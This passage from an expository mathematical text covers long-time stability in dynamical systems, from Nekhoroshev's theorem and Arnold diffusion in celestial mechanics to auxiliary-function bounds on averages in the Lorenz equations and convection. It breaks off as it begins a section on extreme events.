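and start with I₁ = I₂ = 0 and φ₁ = φ₂. Then I₁ = −μt and I₂ = μt is an exact solution, so the actions drift at full speed for ever. The determinant of the second derivatives of h is −1, so this system even satisfies Kolmogorov's condition for the KAM theorem, which requires that determinant not to be zero. The trouble is that the wave sin(φ₁ − φ₂) pushes the actions along the line I₁ = −I₂, and h is constant on that line. The frequencies therefore stay in resonance all the way along it, and the pushes never start to cancel.

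Steepness rules out such flat directions. Roughly, it requires that as one moves away from a point within any line or higher-dimensional affine subspace through it, the slope of h within that subspace reaches at least some fixed power of the distance. A convex h is the simplest case, because its slope along any line increases steadily.

### Averaging and the convex trap

Far from resonances, the proof relies on averaging. A change of coordinates removes a wave cos(k·φ) from the perturbation and leaves a remainder of order μ²/(k·ω). Kolmogorov could repeat this step indefinitely because he followed a single well-chosen torus, but Nekhoroshev had to treat whole regions, which always contain resonances, so the step can be repeated only finitely many times. The usual method removes only the waves with |k| up to some cutoff K. The waves beyond K are already exponentially small because R is analytic.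 After a suitable number of steps, all the remaining terms that change the actions are exponentially small.

Near a resonance, one wave has k·ω close to zero and cannot be removed. It pushes the actions along k. If h is convex, this movement changes k·ω and takes the system out of resonance. The pushes then reverse, and the actions swing back and forth like a pendulum.

Gelfreich and Vieiro turn this picture into a proof for maps, which are step-by-step rules like the standard map. They use only the most resonant tori, those on which the unperturbed motion repeats exactly after some whole number m of steps. By Dirichlet's theorem on approximation by fractions, every state lies close to such a torus with m below a chosen limit N. Near the torus, the system barely moves over m steps, and this slow motion is exponentially close to that of a system with a conserved energy. As a function of the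 actions, that energy is bowl-shaped, with ripples of order mμ, so a state must gain energy to move far from the torus. Each round of m steps changes the energy by only an exponentially small amount, so escape takes exponentially many rounds.

The exponent in the theorem comes from choosing the size of the bowls. Let the bowl around a torus have radius ρ/m. The error per round is about exp(−constant/ρ), so a smaller ρ gives a smaller error. But for a map with d actions, ρ must be at least about N^(−1/d) for the bowls to cover every state, and at least about N√μ for them to be deeper than the ripples. The smallest ρ that satisfies both conditions occurs when the two limits are equal, at N = μ^(−d/(2(d+1))), which gives ρ = μ^(1/(2(d+1))). A map with d actions corresponds to a Hamiltonian system with n = d + 1 degrees of freedom, so the exponent of μ is 1/(2n).

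### An explicit bound for spinning moons

Celletti and colleagues use a version of the theorem with explicit constants for states away from resonances. Suppose that |k·ω| ≥ α for every nonzero k with |k| ≤ K. Let M bound the second derivatives of h, and let E bound the size of the perturbation, including at complex angles with imaginary parts up to s₀. With a simple choice of the theorem's free parameters, the conditions are

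r ≤ α/(2MK) and E ≤ αr/(256K),

and the conclusion is

|I(t) − I(0)| ≤ r for |t| ≤ T = (s₀r/5E) exp(Ks₀/6).

The perturbation must also be analytic for actions up to a distance r into the complex plane. This version does not require steepness, because the actions cannot reach a resonance. A drift of r changes k·ω by at most KMr ≤ α/2.

As an example, suppose a moon makes 0.618 turns per orbit, the golden fraction again, with M = 1 and s₀ = 1. In the table, r and E are the largest values that the conditions allow. One orbit lasts 2π time units.

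| Cutoff K | Drift r | Perturbation E | Guaranteed time, in orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 82,000 |
| 54 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 168 million |
| 88 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 128 billion |

From the first row to the last, E falls by a factor of about 350 and the guaranteed time grows by a factor of about 1.6 million. If the moon orbits once a month, the guaranteed time in the last row is roughly 10 billion years.

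The perturbations of real moons are much larger than these. Celletti and colleagues considered a satellite on a fixed elliptical orbit and tried values of ε, which measures how far the satellite's equator departs from a circle, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². They reduced the perturbation with a few averaging steps before applying the theorem. At ε = 10⁻³, two steps were needed to get a bound, and a third extended it to spins significantly closer to the resonances. At ε = 10⁻², the method needed three steps and still failed in wide bands around the resonances, especially the one in which the satellite turns once per orbit, as the Moon does. Where the method worked, the guaranteed confinement time shortened as the spin approached a resonance.

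This model has two degrees of freedom, so KAM tori can already confine the spin for ever. Celletti and colleagues also treated two elongated bodies whose spins affect each other. That system has three degrees of freedom, so tori cannot confine the spins and a long finite bound is more useful. With ε = 10⁻⁵ for both bodies, the method failed for most starting spins after one averaging step but succeeded for most after two. The theorem is proved, but these applications are numerical because Celletti and colleagues dropped terms smaller than 10⁻²⁰ without bounding their effect.

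### Arnold diffusion

Nekhoroshev's theorem limits the speed of any drift, but it does not show that drift happens. Arnold gave the first example in 1964, a pendulum coupled to a rotator:

H = ½(I₁² + I₂²) + g(cos φ₁ − 1)(1 + η(sin φ₂ + cos t)).

The first angle belongs to the pendulum, which stands upright at φ₁ = 0, and the second belongs to the rotator. When η = 0 the two do not interact, and the rotator keeps its action I₂ for ever. When η is positive,

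dI₂/dt = gη(1 − cos φ₁) cos φ₂.

No force acts on the rotator while the pendulum is exactly upright. So for each value of I₂ there is an invariant torus on which the pendulum stays balanced and the rotator turns steadily. If the pendulum starts slightly off balance, it swings through a full turn and comes back almost upright. During the swing, I₂ rises or falls a little, depending on the rotator's angle at the time.

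Arnold proved that some trajectories leave one of these tori and arrive at a neighbouring torus with a slightly different I₂. He called a series of tori connected in this way a transition chain. Some trajectories follow the whole chain, so their I₂ changes by a fixed amount however small η is, although the change takes longer when η is smaller. This drift is the original form of Arnold diffusion.

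To first order in η, a single swing changes I₂ by at most 2πηI₂/sinh(πI₂/(2√g)). For I₂ = 1, this is 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ η when g = 0.01 and 7.6 × 10⁻⁶⁸ η when g = 0.0001. A weaker pendulum swings more slowly, so the rotator turns many times during each swing and the pushes cancel almost completely. The drift is exponentially slow, as Nekhoroshev's theorem requires.

### Proved escape in three-body problems

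Arnold believed that transition chains also exist in the problem of three bodies under gravity. Capiński and Gidea (2025), in *Arnold Diffusion in the Full Three-Body Problem*, proved a result of this kind for Neptune, its moon Triton and a small asteroid, which attract one another and move in one plane. If the asteroid had no mass, its energy in the frame that rotates with Triton would be conserved. They showed that for every asteroid mass above zero and up to about a million kilograms, there is a trajectory along which this energy changes by more than 10⁻¹¹ in normalised units, a bound that does not shrink with the mass.

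The change is tiny, roughly the energy needed to lift each kilogram of the asteroid 0.02 millimetres on Earth. The time is inversely proportional to the square root of the asteroid's mass. Their formula gives between 100 and 2,500 years for an asteroid of a million kilograms, and between about 100,000 and 2.5 million years for one of a single kilogram. This is much faster than the exponentially slow drift in Arnold's example, because the motion of a massless asteroid near Neptune and Triton is already chaotic. The unperturbed system is therefore not integrable, and Nekhoroshev's theorem does not apply.

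The proof uses a path on which the asteroid leaves a small periodic orbit between Neptune and Triton, goes around Triton and returns. Capiński and Gidea found this path by ordinary numerical exploration and placed a series of checkpoints along it. They divided the possible starting states into 90,000 small boxes. For each box, they used interval arithmetic to show that some trajectories pass every checkpoint, gain energy and arrive where another such trip can begin. Trips can therefore follow one another, so a finite computation covers arbitrarily long journeys. The computation took less than 13 hours on one node of a supercomputer. A poor choice of path would have made the program fail but could not have led to a false theorem. The theorem covers specially chosen trajectories and gives no estimate of how common they are.

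A second result comes closer to describing typical behaviour, but for a less realistic system. The asteroid belt has gaps, called Kirkwood gaps, at certain resonances with Jupiter. In the largest, an asteroid would orbit three times for each orbit of Jupiter. If its eccentricity reached about 0.39, it would start to cross Mars's orbit and could collide with Mars or be thrown out. *Stochastic behavior along mean motion resonances in the restricted planar 3-body problem* (Guardia, Kaloshin and colleagues, 2026) proves that for many starting states in this gap, the asteroid's eccentricity behaves like a random walk. All the randomness comes from the choice of starting state. The walk's time scale is proportional to the inverse square of Jupiter's eccentricity, so halving Jupiter's eccentricity makes the asteroid's eccentricity take four times as long to spread.

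The theorem of Guardia and colleagues assumes that Jupiter's eccentricity is much smaller than the square root of its mass relative to the Sun's, but it is actually about 1.6 times that square root. The random-looking trajectories start from a special fractal-like set, and Guardia and colleagues only conjecture that such trajectories fill a substantial volume. KAM tori exist in the same model, so regular and random-looking trajectories occur side by side.

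### The inner planets

The orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. By the formula for forecast limits, an error of one metre in a planet's position grows to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in roughly 130 million years. Yet the planets have kept their orbits for billions of years. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, estimate a chance of about 1% that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable in the next 5 billion years. They estimate that it takes 30 to 40 billion years for half of simulated futures to become unstable.

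These figures are frequencies in simulations, and no theorem proves that the inner planets stay confined for anything like that long. Conservation of energy and angular momentum does not help prove this, because the outer planets hold so much of both that a small transfer could destabilise the inner ones.

Nekhoroshev's theorem probably does not explain the long lifetime either. It describes systems in which tori fill most of the phase space. If it applied here, at least some starting states near the real one should lie on a torus and have a Lyapunov exponent of zero. In more than 1,000 simulated solutions, the distribution of exponents did not extend down to zero, and 99% of the Lyapunov times were below about 10 million years. Mogavero and colleagues conclude that tori are rare near the real orbits, if any exist there, and that exponentially slow Arnold diffusion does not explain the long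 lifetime.

They looked for the cause in a simplified model that replaces each planet with a ring of mass spread along its orbit and prescribes the motion of the outer planets. The model has eight degrees of freedom, no exact conserved quantity and eight positive Lyapunov exponents. The smallest exponent corresponds to a time of about 500 million years, a hundred times the Lyapunov time, which suggested that some combinations of the actions change far more slowly than the rest.

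To find those combinations, Mogavero and colleagues listed the resonances that occur along a simulated solution and ranked them by strength. A wave cos(k·φ) pushes the actions only along k, so it leaves a weighted sum γ·I unchanged whenever γ·k = 0. The 30 strongest resonances push in only six of the eight independent directions, so they leave two independent sums unchanged. They also leave unchanged a third quantity, which resembles an energy. Weaker resonances, due mainly to Saturn and Uranus, do change these three quasi-conserved quantities, but the strongest of these weaker resonances is only about a twentieth as wide, in frequency, as the strongest resonance overall.

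The three quantities drift, and nobody has proved a bound on how fast. If they were exactly constant, confinement would nearly follow. One of them is the sum of the four actions that measure how tilted the orbits are. Actions in this model are never negative, so a fixed sum would limit each of the four. The energy-like quantity is approximately a weighted sum of all eight actions, and the weights of the four eccentricity actions all have the same sign. A fixed value of this quantity would therefore limit the eccentricities too, once the tilts are limited.

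Two tests provide evidence that the quasi-conserved quantities matter. The first used a standard statistical method, without the resonance list, to find the slowest-changing combinations of actions in 10,800 simulated solutions. These combinations were usually much closer to the quasi-conserved quantities than random combinations would be.

In a second, more direct test, Mogavero and colleagues removed all forcing by the outer planets except one slow cycle that comes mostly from Jupiter. This left the largest Lyapunov exponents almost unchanged but made the quasi-conserved quantities drift much more slowly. The time needed for a 1% chance of instability rose from 5 billion to about 20 billion years in the more accurate of two versions of the model, and from about 15 billion to more than 100 billion years in the less accurate one. The inner planets' lifetime therefore depends much more on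 how fast these quantities drift than on the Lyapunov time. The less accurate version makes the planets seem considerably more stable than they are because it leaves out some small terms in the eccentricities and tilts.

### Passing stars

Nearly all of these simulations treat the solar system as isolated, but other stars sometimes pass close to it. A distant star pulls the Sun and the planets almost equally, and only the difference disturbs the orbits. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, measured the difference in velocity that a passage produces for each unit of distance from the Sun,

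2Gm/(vb²),

where G is the gravitational constant, m is the star's mass, v its speed and b the distance at which it would pass if it moved in a straight line. The strongest passage in the next 5 billion years largely determines the effect on the planets, and its likely strength varies by more than a factor of 1,000.

Kaib and Raymond ran 1,000 simulations of the next 5 billion years with realistic passing stars and 1,000 with the stars' masses reduced a thousandfold. In five simulations from the first group and one from the second, the solar system lost at least one planet. These counts are too small to give reliable odds, and the method may underestimate Mercury's instability. Kaib and Raymond therefore ran further sets of simulations, each with one especially strong stellar passage of a kind that has a 5% chance of happening over 5 billion years. They estimate that passing stars raise the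 odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable by about 50 to 80%. They put the chance of losing Mars at about 0.3% and the chance of a planetary collision or ejection involving the Earth at about 0.2%.

Passing stars also change when instability is likely and which planets it affects. Without them, instability almost always begins with Mercury and takes billions of years to develop, whereas a star could pass at any time. In one simulation, a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass came within 55 Earth–Sun distances of the Sun after 1.3 billion years. Mars was lost well before Mercury, and every inner planet eventually collided with another or left the solar system. Kaib and Raymond conclude that passing stars are the most likely cause of instability over the next 4 to 4.5 billion years.

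Earlier studies that treated the solar system as isolated had found Pluto's orbit completely stable over 5 billion years, but Pluto was lost in 39 of the 1,000 simulations that included passing stars. A proof that Pluto is stable in the isolated system would not have revealed this risk, because the Hamiltonian in such a proof does not include passing stars.

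## Proved bounds on long-time averages

Proving that a trajectory stays in a bounded region does not show how long it spends in each part of that region. For example, the absorbing ball for the Lorenz equations extends up to z = 77, so the ball alone does not rule out a trajectory whose average z is close to 77. A different kind of inequality shows that the long-run average of z is at most 27.

### Averages from one identity

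For a function Φ of the state, let ⟨Φ⟩ be its long-time average along a trajectory, meaning the limit of its average from time 0 to T as T grows. (If that average never settles, ⟨Φ⟩ is its largest limiting value.) On a bounded trajectory, the rate of change of any smooth auxiliary function V averages to zero, because its average from time 0 to T is (V(x(T)) − V(x(0)))/T. Since dV/dt = f·∇V, adding this zero to ⟨Φ⟩ gives

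⟨Φ⟩ = ⟨Φ + f·∇V⟩ ≤ max over states of (Φ + f·∇V).

With V = 0, this bound is just the maximum of Φ. With a good auxiliary function V, f·∇V is negative where Φ is high and positive where Φ is low, so adding it to Φ lowers the maximum without changing the long-time average. An absorbing set guarantees that V stays bounded along each trajectory, and the maximum needs to cover only the states inside the set.

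### The mean of z in the Lorenz equations

Each choice of V gives an equation between averages. Three simple choices are enough to bound ⟨z⟩.

| V | dV/dt | Resulting equation |
|---|---|---|
| z | xy − βz | ⟨xy⟩ = β⟨z⟩ |
| x²/(2σ) | xy − x² | ⟨x²⟩ = ⟨xy⟩ |
| (y² + z²)/2 | rxy − y² − βz² | ⟨y²⟩ = r⟨xy⟩ − β⟨z²⟩ |

Together they give

⟨(x − y)²⟩ = ⟨x²⟩ − 2⟨xy⟩ + ⟨y²⟩ = β( (r − 1)⟨z⟩ − ⟨z²⟩ ).

The left-hand side cannot be negative, so ⟨z²⟩ ≤ (r − 1)⟨z⟩. The mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, so ⟨z⟩² ≤ (r − 1)⟨z⟩, and so ⟨z⟩ ≤ r − 1, which is 27 at the standard values. At the two states of steady circulation z is 27, so no smaller bound holds for every trajectory. In *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, Goluskin (2018) credits this result to Willem Malkus.

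A single auxiliary function does the same work. With V = (x²/10 + y² + z² − 54z)/144,

27 − z − dV/dt = (z − 27)²/27 + (x − y)²/72,

which is never negative. This version also covers finite times. Inside the ball of radius 40, V varies by at most 18.1, so once a trajectory is in the ball, its average z over the next T time units is at most 27 + 18.1/T. Over 100 time units, that is 27.2.

Goluskin also followed a chaotic trajectory for ten million time units and found a mean z of 23.55, so the bound of 27 is about 15% higher than the typical value. The equations in the table imply that ⟨z⟩(27 − ⟨z⟩) equals the variance of z plus ⟨(x − y)²⟩/β. The variance of z accounts for 3.16 of the 3.45 gap between the bound and the mean, and the differences between x and y account for the rest.

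The product xy measures the heat that the circulation carries upward. It is negative on parts of the attractor, where heat briefly flows downward, but its long-time average equals ⟨x²⟩ and so cannot be negative. The average also cannot exceed 72, the value of xy at the steady states. In this model, therefore, irregular motion cannot carry more heat in the long run than steady circulation does.

### The duality theorem

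Such bounds are not always this easy to find, but in principle a suitable V always exists. Tobasco and colleagues proved that if trajectories never leave a closed, bounded region B, then

max over starts in B of ⟨Φ⟩ = inf over V of max over x in B of (Φ + f·∇V).

The infimum (inf) is the value that the bounds approach as V improves, whether or not any V reaches it. A well-chosen V therefore gives a bound as close as one likes to the true maximum.

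The proof replaces trajectories with probability measures. An invariant measure μ is a distribution of states that the flow leaves unchanged, such as the long-run share of time a trajectory spends in each part of B. Every long-time average of Φ is an average over some invariant measure. Conversely, by the ergodic theorem, some trajectory has a long-time average equal to the largest average over any invariant measure. The left-hand side is therefore the maximum of ∫Φ dμ over invariant μ.

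The function V comes in because μ is invariant exactly when ∫ f·∇V dμ = 0 for every V. If μ is not invariant, some V gives a nonzero integral, and multiplying this V by a large enough number of the right sign makes the integral as negative as one likes. Maximizing over invariant measures therefore gives the same value as taking, over all measures, the maximum of

inf over V of ∫ (Φ + f·∇V) dμ.

This integral is linear in μ and in V, and the set of measures is compact, so a standard minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum over μ and the infimum over V. After the swap, the maximum is taken with V fixed, and the best μ puts all its weight on a single state where Φ + f·∇V is highest. This gives the right-hand side.

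In *Optimal time averages in non-autonomous nonlinear dynamical systems*, Doering and McMillan (2020) show that the search for the auxiliary function V is convex, since the average of two auxiliary functions gives a bound no worse than the average of their bounds. They also cite a theorem that, for polynomial equations on suitable regions, the bounds found with polynomial V and the sum-of-squares method converge to the true maximum as the degree goes to infinity. The theorem does not give the degree needed for a given accuracy.

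For the average of z⁴ in the Lorenz equations, a moderate degree is enough. Tobasco and colleagues obtained these bounds:

| Degree of V | Upper bound on ⟨z⁴⟩ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 635,908 |
| 6 | 595,152 |
| 8 | 592,935 |
| 10 | 592,827.568 |
| 12 | 592,827.344 |

The shortest periodic orbit, which circles each steady state once, has an average of 592,827.338. The best upper bound exceeds this by about one part in a hundred million, so this orbit very probably has the largest average. The bounds were computed with a high-precision solver rather than exact arithmetic. Goluskin used interval arithmetic to control the solver's error and obtained a bound 0.026% above the orbit's average, but the step that sets up the problem still had small rounding errors.

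A nearly optimal V also shows where the extreme trajectories are. If a trajectory's average comes within ε of the bound U, then the nonnegative quantity U − Φ − f·∇V has an average of at most ε, so it can exceed a level M for at most a fraction ε/M of the time. With the degree-10 V, ε is about 0.23 for the shortest orbit. Taking M = 1,000, Tobasco and colleagues concluded that any trajectory with an average this high spends at least 99.97% of its time in a thin region around that orbit.

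### Bounds that include unstable trajectories

The best bound on the mean of z⁴ is very close to the true maximum, but that maximum belongs to an unstable orbit that almost no starting state leads to. In the Lorenz equations, the bound is still only slightly above the mean for the chaotic trajectory, which is about 579,300, or 2.3% less than the mean for the shortest orbit.

Requiring a bound to hold for every trajectory can weaken it much more. Doering and McMillan use the earlier example dx/dt = x − x³ with Φ = x². The average of x² is 1 on every trajectory except the one that starts at 0. The auxiliary function V = x²/2 proves that no average is higher, because 1 − x² − dV/dt = (1 − x²)² ≥ 0. But the best lower bound for all trajectories is 0 rather than 1, because the trajectory that starts at the unstable state x = 0 stays there.

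Goluskin tried to exclude the two steady states of the Lorenz system by imposing the inequality only on a region that omits them, but ran into numerical difficulties. He knew of no method for excluding unstable orbits inside the attractor. It is sometimes right to include unstable orbits, because a controller can hold a chaotic system on one.

The Lyapunov exponent is the long-time average of the growth rate of the logarithm of the gap between two neighbouring trajectories. This rate is v·Df(x)v, where v is the unit vector along the gap and Df is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. It depends only on x and v, so an auxiliary function of both can bound the exponent from above without the need to compute any trajectory. *Computation of attractor dimension and maximal sums of Lyapunov exponents* (2025) applies this approach to sums of exponents and to the dimension of the attractor.

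### The background method for heat transport

The Lorenz equations simplify Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid layer between a hot lower plate and a cold upper plate. For the full problem the state is a pair of fields, the velocity u and the temperature T. In suitable units the layer has height 1, T is 1 at the bottom and 0 at the top, and

∂T/∂t + u·∇T = ΔT
(1/Pr)(∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u) + ∇p = Δu + Ra T e, ∇·u = 0,

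where e is the upward unit vector. The Rayleigh number Ra compares buoyancy with viscosity and heat diffusion, and the Prandtl number Pr is the ratio of viscosity to heat diffusivity. The Nusselt number Nu is the average upward heat flux divided by the flux that conduction alone would carry. If w is the upward velocity and ⟨ ⟩ now also averages over the layer, then Nu = 1 + ⟨wT⟩.

In the 1990s Charles Doering and Peter Constantin developed the background method, which bounds Nu in terms of Ra. It starts from two balances. Multiplying the temperature equation by T and averaging gives Nu = ⟨|∇T|²⟩, and multiplying the velocity equation by u and averaging gives ⟨|∇u|²⟩ = Ra⟨wT⟩ = Ra(Nu − 1).

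Next, write T = τ(z) + θ, where z is now the height and τ is any fixed profile that falls from 1 at the bottom to 0 at the top. This is the background profile, and θ is zero at both plates. Multiplying the equation for θ by θ and averaging gives

⟨|∇θ|²⟩ = −⟨τ′ ∂θ/∂z⟩ − ⟨τ′wθ⟩.

Combining this with Nu = ⟨|τ′e + ∇θ|²⟩ and a multiple a of the velocity balance, with a between 0 and 1, leads to

(1 − a)Nu + a = ⟨τ′²⟩ − G, where G = ⟨ (a/Ra)|∇u|² + |∇θ|² + 2τ′wθ ⟩.

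If G is never negative, whatever the fields u and θ, then

Nu ≤ (⟨τ′²⟩ − a)/(1 − a).

The condition that G ≥ 0 for all incompressible u and all θ that vanish at the plates is the spectral constraint.

A simple profile is enough to complete the proof. Let τ fall by ½ across a thin layer of thickness δ at each plate and stay constant in between. Then ⟨τ′²⟩ = 1/(2δ), so a thicker layer gives a better bound. But only the term 2τ′wθ in G can be negative, and it acts only inside these layers. Since w and θ are zero at the plate, each of them at distance s from the plate is at most √s times the root of the integral of its squared vertical derivative. Integrating the product over both layers shows that the term is at least −(δ/2)XY, where X² = ⟨|∇u|²⟩ and Y² = ⟨|∇θ|²⟩. The positive terms are (a/Ra)X² + Y², which is at least 2√(a/Ra) XY. The constraint therefore holds if δ = 4√(a/Ra). With a = ⅓,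 the best choice, the result is

Nu ≤ 0.325 Ra^(1/2).

*The background method* (Fantuzzi, Arslan and Wynn, 2021) explains that such proofs amount to choosing a quadratic V. For convection, V is a weighted sum of the kinetic energy and the squared distance of the temperature field from a fixed profile. The bound holds even if the velocity blows up, because Leray's weak solutions satisfy the energy inequalities in the direction the proof requires.

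### Proved exponents and measured exponents

Ding and Kerswell (2019), in *Exhausting the background approach for bounding the heat transport in Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, quote the best constant for no-slip plates as 0.026, from a 2003 computation that optimized the profile. This optimization makes the bound about twelve times smaller but leaves the exponent at ½. Ding and Kerswell put the exponent in most experiments at about 0.31. When Ra grows a millionfold, Ra^(1/2) grows by a factor of 1,000 and Ra^0.31 by only about 72.

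The true exponent at very large Ra is uncertain. *A lower bound on the Nusselt number in stochastically forced Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (Földes and Park, 2026) reports measured exponents between 0.28 and 0.38. Experiments and simulations reach only about Ra = 10¹⁷, while the atmosphere and oceans can exceed 10²⁰. In a classical argument for ⅓, Malkus treated the thin layer at each plate, of thickness δ, as a small convection cell on the verge of instability. The layer's own Rayleigh number, proportional to Ra δ³, then stays near its critical value, so δ scales like Ra^(−1/3) and Nu, proportional to 1/δ, scales like Ra^(1/3). In the proof above, δ has to shrink faster, like Ra^(−1/2), because the spectral constraint must hold for every incompressible velocity field, including many that buoyancy could never produce.

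Other arguments predict that real convection eventually reaches the exponent ½. *Optimal heat transport at the edge of energy stability* (Ding, Wen and Li, 2026) reports that no known exact solution of the equations has an exponent above ⅓, and that it is still open whether any flow can. Some unstable steady solutions carry considerably more heat than turbulence does at the same Ra, so even a perfect V could not give a bound below the heat transport of those solutions.

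The proved exponent depends on the plates and the fluid. Fluid slides without friction along a free-slip plate. An infinite Prandtl number describes a fluid so viscous that its velocity responds instantly to the temperature, as in models of the Earth's mantle.

| Plates and fluid | Proved upper bound on Nu grows like |
|---|---|
| No-slip, finite Prandtl number | Ra^(1/2) |
| No-slip, infinite Prandtl number | Ra^(1/3) |
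| Free-slip, two dimensions, any Prandtl number | Ra^(5/12) |
| Free-slip, three dimensions, infinite Prandtl number | Ra^(5/12) |

At infinite Prandtl number the temperature determines the velocity, so the spectral constraint has to hold for far fewer velocity fields, and a thicker layer satisfies it.

### Where quadratic functions fall short

An obvious way to try to lower the exponent is to use more of the equations in the proof. The simple method uses only the horizontal average of the temperature equation and the energy balance from the velocity equation. Ding and Kerswell also let the background temperature vary horizontally and added a background velocity, but in two dimensions with free-slip plates the best bound stayed at 0.055 Ra^(1/2). Their argument about the background velocity followed one branch of optimal solutions and did not rule out a separate branch.

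Fantuzzi and colleagues proved that, for free-slip plates, including a background velocity cannot improve the bound. Reversing both horizontal directions changes neither the equations nor the heat flux, so if some V gives a bound, the reversed V gives the same bound. The average of the two also gives that bound, and the background velocity cancels in the average.

For infinite Prandtl number, Nobili and Otto (2016), in *Limitations of the background field method applied to Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, proved that no background temperature profile can give a bound that grows more slowly than Ra^(1/3)(ln Ra)^(1/15). Another proof, which also uses the fact that T stays between 0 and 1, gives Ra^(1/3)(ln ln Ra)^(1/3). This is smaller for large enough Ra, so the background method cannot find the true growth rate. But if constants are ignored, the second expression is smaller only when Ra has more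 than 140,000 digits, so this limitation has no practical importance at realistic values. Földes and Park report that later work removed the logarithms.

The fact that T stays between 0 and 1 is a kind of confinement result. Fantuzzi and colleagues note that requiring the inequality for V only inside an absorbing set can improve the bound and never makes it worse. Another way to improve the bound is to use a non-quadratic V, which has already given better bounds for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. But non-quadratic choices generally lead to inequalities much harder than the eigenvalue problem that a quadratic V gives.

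Ding and colleagues looked for a physical meaning in the extreme profiles. They required the average temperature profile to satisfy the averaged temperature equation and to be exactly on the edge of the energy-stability condition, which resembles the spectral constraint. These conditions select a flow state with Nu ≈ 0.0245 Ra^(1/2), about 7% below the best proved bound. This value is not itself a bound, and it does not show that real convection reaches this level. In simulations with Ra between 10⁶ and 10⁸, they also added a heat source that makes the profile an exact solution for a fluid at rest. Convection died out whenever Ra was at or below the value for which they had designed the profile.

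### Shear flow and rotation

Doering and Constantin first applied the method to plane Couette flow, in which two parallel walls a distance d apart slide past each other at relative speed U. They bounded the rate at which friction turns kinetic energy into heat, which is εU³/d per unit mass, where ε has no units. The upper bound on ε at high Reynolds numbers fell from 0.0884 in 1992 to 0.008553 in 2003, and the 2003 bound is still the best known (Rajkotia-Zaheer and Goluskin, 2025, *Bounds on dissipation in three-dimensional planar shear flows*).

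The computation behind the 2003 figure checked the spectral constraint only for velocity fields that do not vary along the direction of the flow, and assumed without proof that the worst field is of this kind. A bound for those fields alone would be useless, because every flow of that type decays to smooth, laminar motion. Rajkotia-Zaheer and Goluskin derived a test that can confirm the assumption without three-dimensional computations. It works for Waleffe flow, in which a force that varies like a sine between two walls drives the fluid, and the trend suggests that it works at every Reynolds number. For Couette flow the test fails above a Reynolds number of about 254, so they checked the constraint directly for three-dimensional fields and found that it held throughout the moderate range they computed. At higher Reynolds numbers, the figure of 0.008553 still depends on extrapolation.

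The Coriolis force acts at right angles to the velocity, so it does no work and drops out of the energy balance. A proof that uses only this balance therefore gives the same bound for a rotating fluid, such as a planet's core, as for one that does not rotate. Zhang, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly rotating internally heated convection*, avoided this limitation by starting from simplified equations for very fast rotation and infinite Prandtl number, in which the temperature determines the velocity through a linear relation that includes the rotation.

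Their fluid is heated evenly throughout and cooled at both plates. Let R measure the strength of the heating and let E be the Ekman number, which is small when rotation is fast. Only the combination S = RE^(4/3) matters. When S is below 5.82, the fluid settles into a state of rest with a mean temperature of 1/12. When S is at least 19.2, the mean temperature is at least

0.66 S^(−3/4) − 1.51 S^(−3/2).

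At S = 100 this is 0.019, so convection cannot cool the layer below 23% of its temperature at rest. For the Earth's core E is about 10⁻¹⁵, while simulations and experiments are limited to values above about 10⁻⁸, so a proved bound covers conditions that neither can reach. However, the bound applies to the simplified equations, which differ from the full ones by an error of order E^(1/3).

### Random forcing and lower bounds

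A lower bound on the heat carried by convection is harder to prove than an upper bound. The method is the same with the inequality reversed, since Φ + f·∇V ≥ L at every state implies ⟨Φ⟩ ≥ L. But the fluid at rest, with T = 1 − z, is an exact solution with Nu = 1 at every Rayleigh number, so no lower bound above 1 can hold for all solutions, even though this state is extremely unstable at high Ra.

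Földes and Park removed this obstacle by adding random fluctuations of size σ to the temperature equation, so that the fluid can never remain at rest. For two-dimensional convection with free-slip plates and infinite Prandtl number, they proved that

Nu − 1 ≥ c(σ³Ra)^(7/192)

for every starting temperature with finite L² norm, provided that σ³Ra is at least C(1 + log(1/σ))^(192/7). Here Nu is an expected value, σ is at most 1, and c and C depend only on the width of the layer.

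The usual inequality for V fails near the state of rest, where little heat flows. Földes and Park showed that the inequality only needs to hold on average over a short time. When the heat flux is low, the noise pushes the temperature along an unstable direction, and the fluid soon leaves the low-flux states with a probability bounded below by a positive constant. The heat it carries afterwards makes up for the initial shortfall.

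Földes and Park know of no earlier lower bound on the Nusselt number Nu that grows with the Rayleigh number Ra without unproved assumptions about the flow. Their bound is very weak, since Ra must grow by a factor of about 180 million for the guaranteed value of Nu − 1 to double, but they did not try to optimize the exponent. The noise can be arbitrarily small, but reducing its strength σ from 1 to 0.1 raises the Ra at which the theorem starts to apply by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

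## Extreme events inside a bounded set

A bound on a quantity's long-run average does not limit how high the quantity may briefly rise, and in many systems a brief peak causes the damage. An extreme event is a rare, short and large excursion of some chosen quantity Φ. Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Extreme Events*, define the extreme event set as all states where Φ exceeds a threshold c, and an event as any passage of the trajectory through that set.

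The choice of c is a convention. Some studies of turbulence use two standard deviations above the mean, and others use the top 1% of recorded values. Nag Chowdhury, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Extreme events in dynamical systems and random walkers*, point out that extreme events such as epileptic seizures can be frequent, and that a birth on a leap day is rare without being extreme. In laboratory turbulence, *Finding a reconnection in a vortex-haystack* (2026) reports bursts of energy transfer thousands of times stronger than the mean. The ten strongest bursts in one set of runs lasted, on average, only about three times the characteristic time of the smallest eddies.

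Confinement rules out an extreme event only if the extreme event set lies entirely outside the confining set. If the two sets overlap, the system can stay inside the confining set and still undergo an extreme event.

### Can z reach 60 in the Lorenz equations?

Suppose a Lorenz system causes damage whenever z exceeds 60. The absorbing ball extends to z = 77, so it does not rule out such values.

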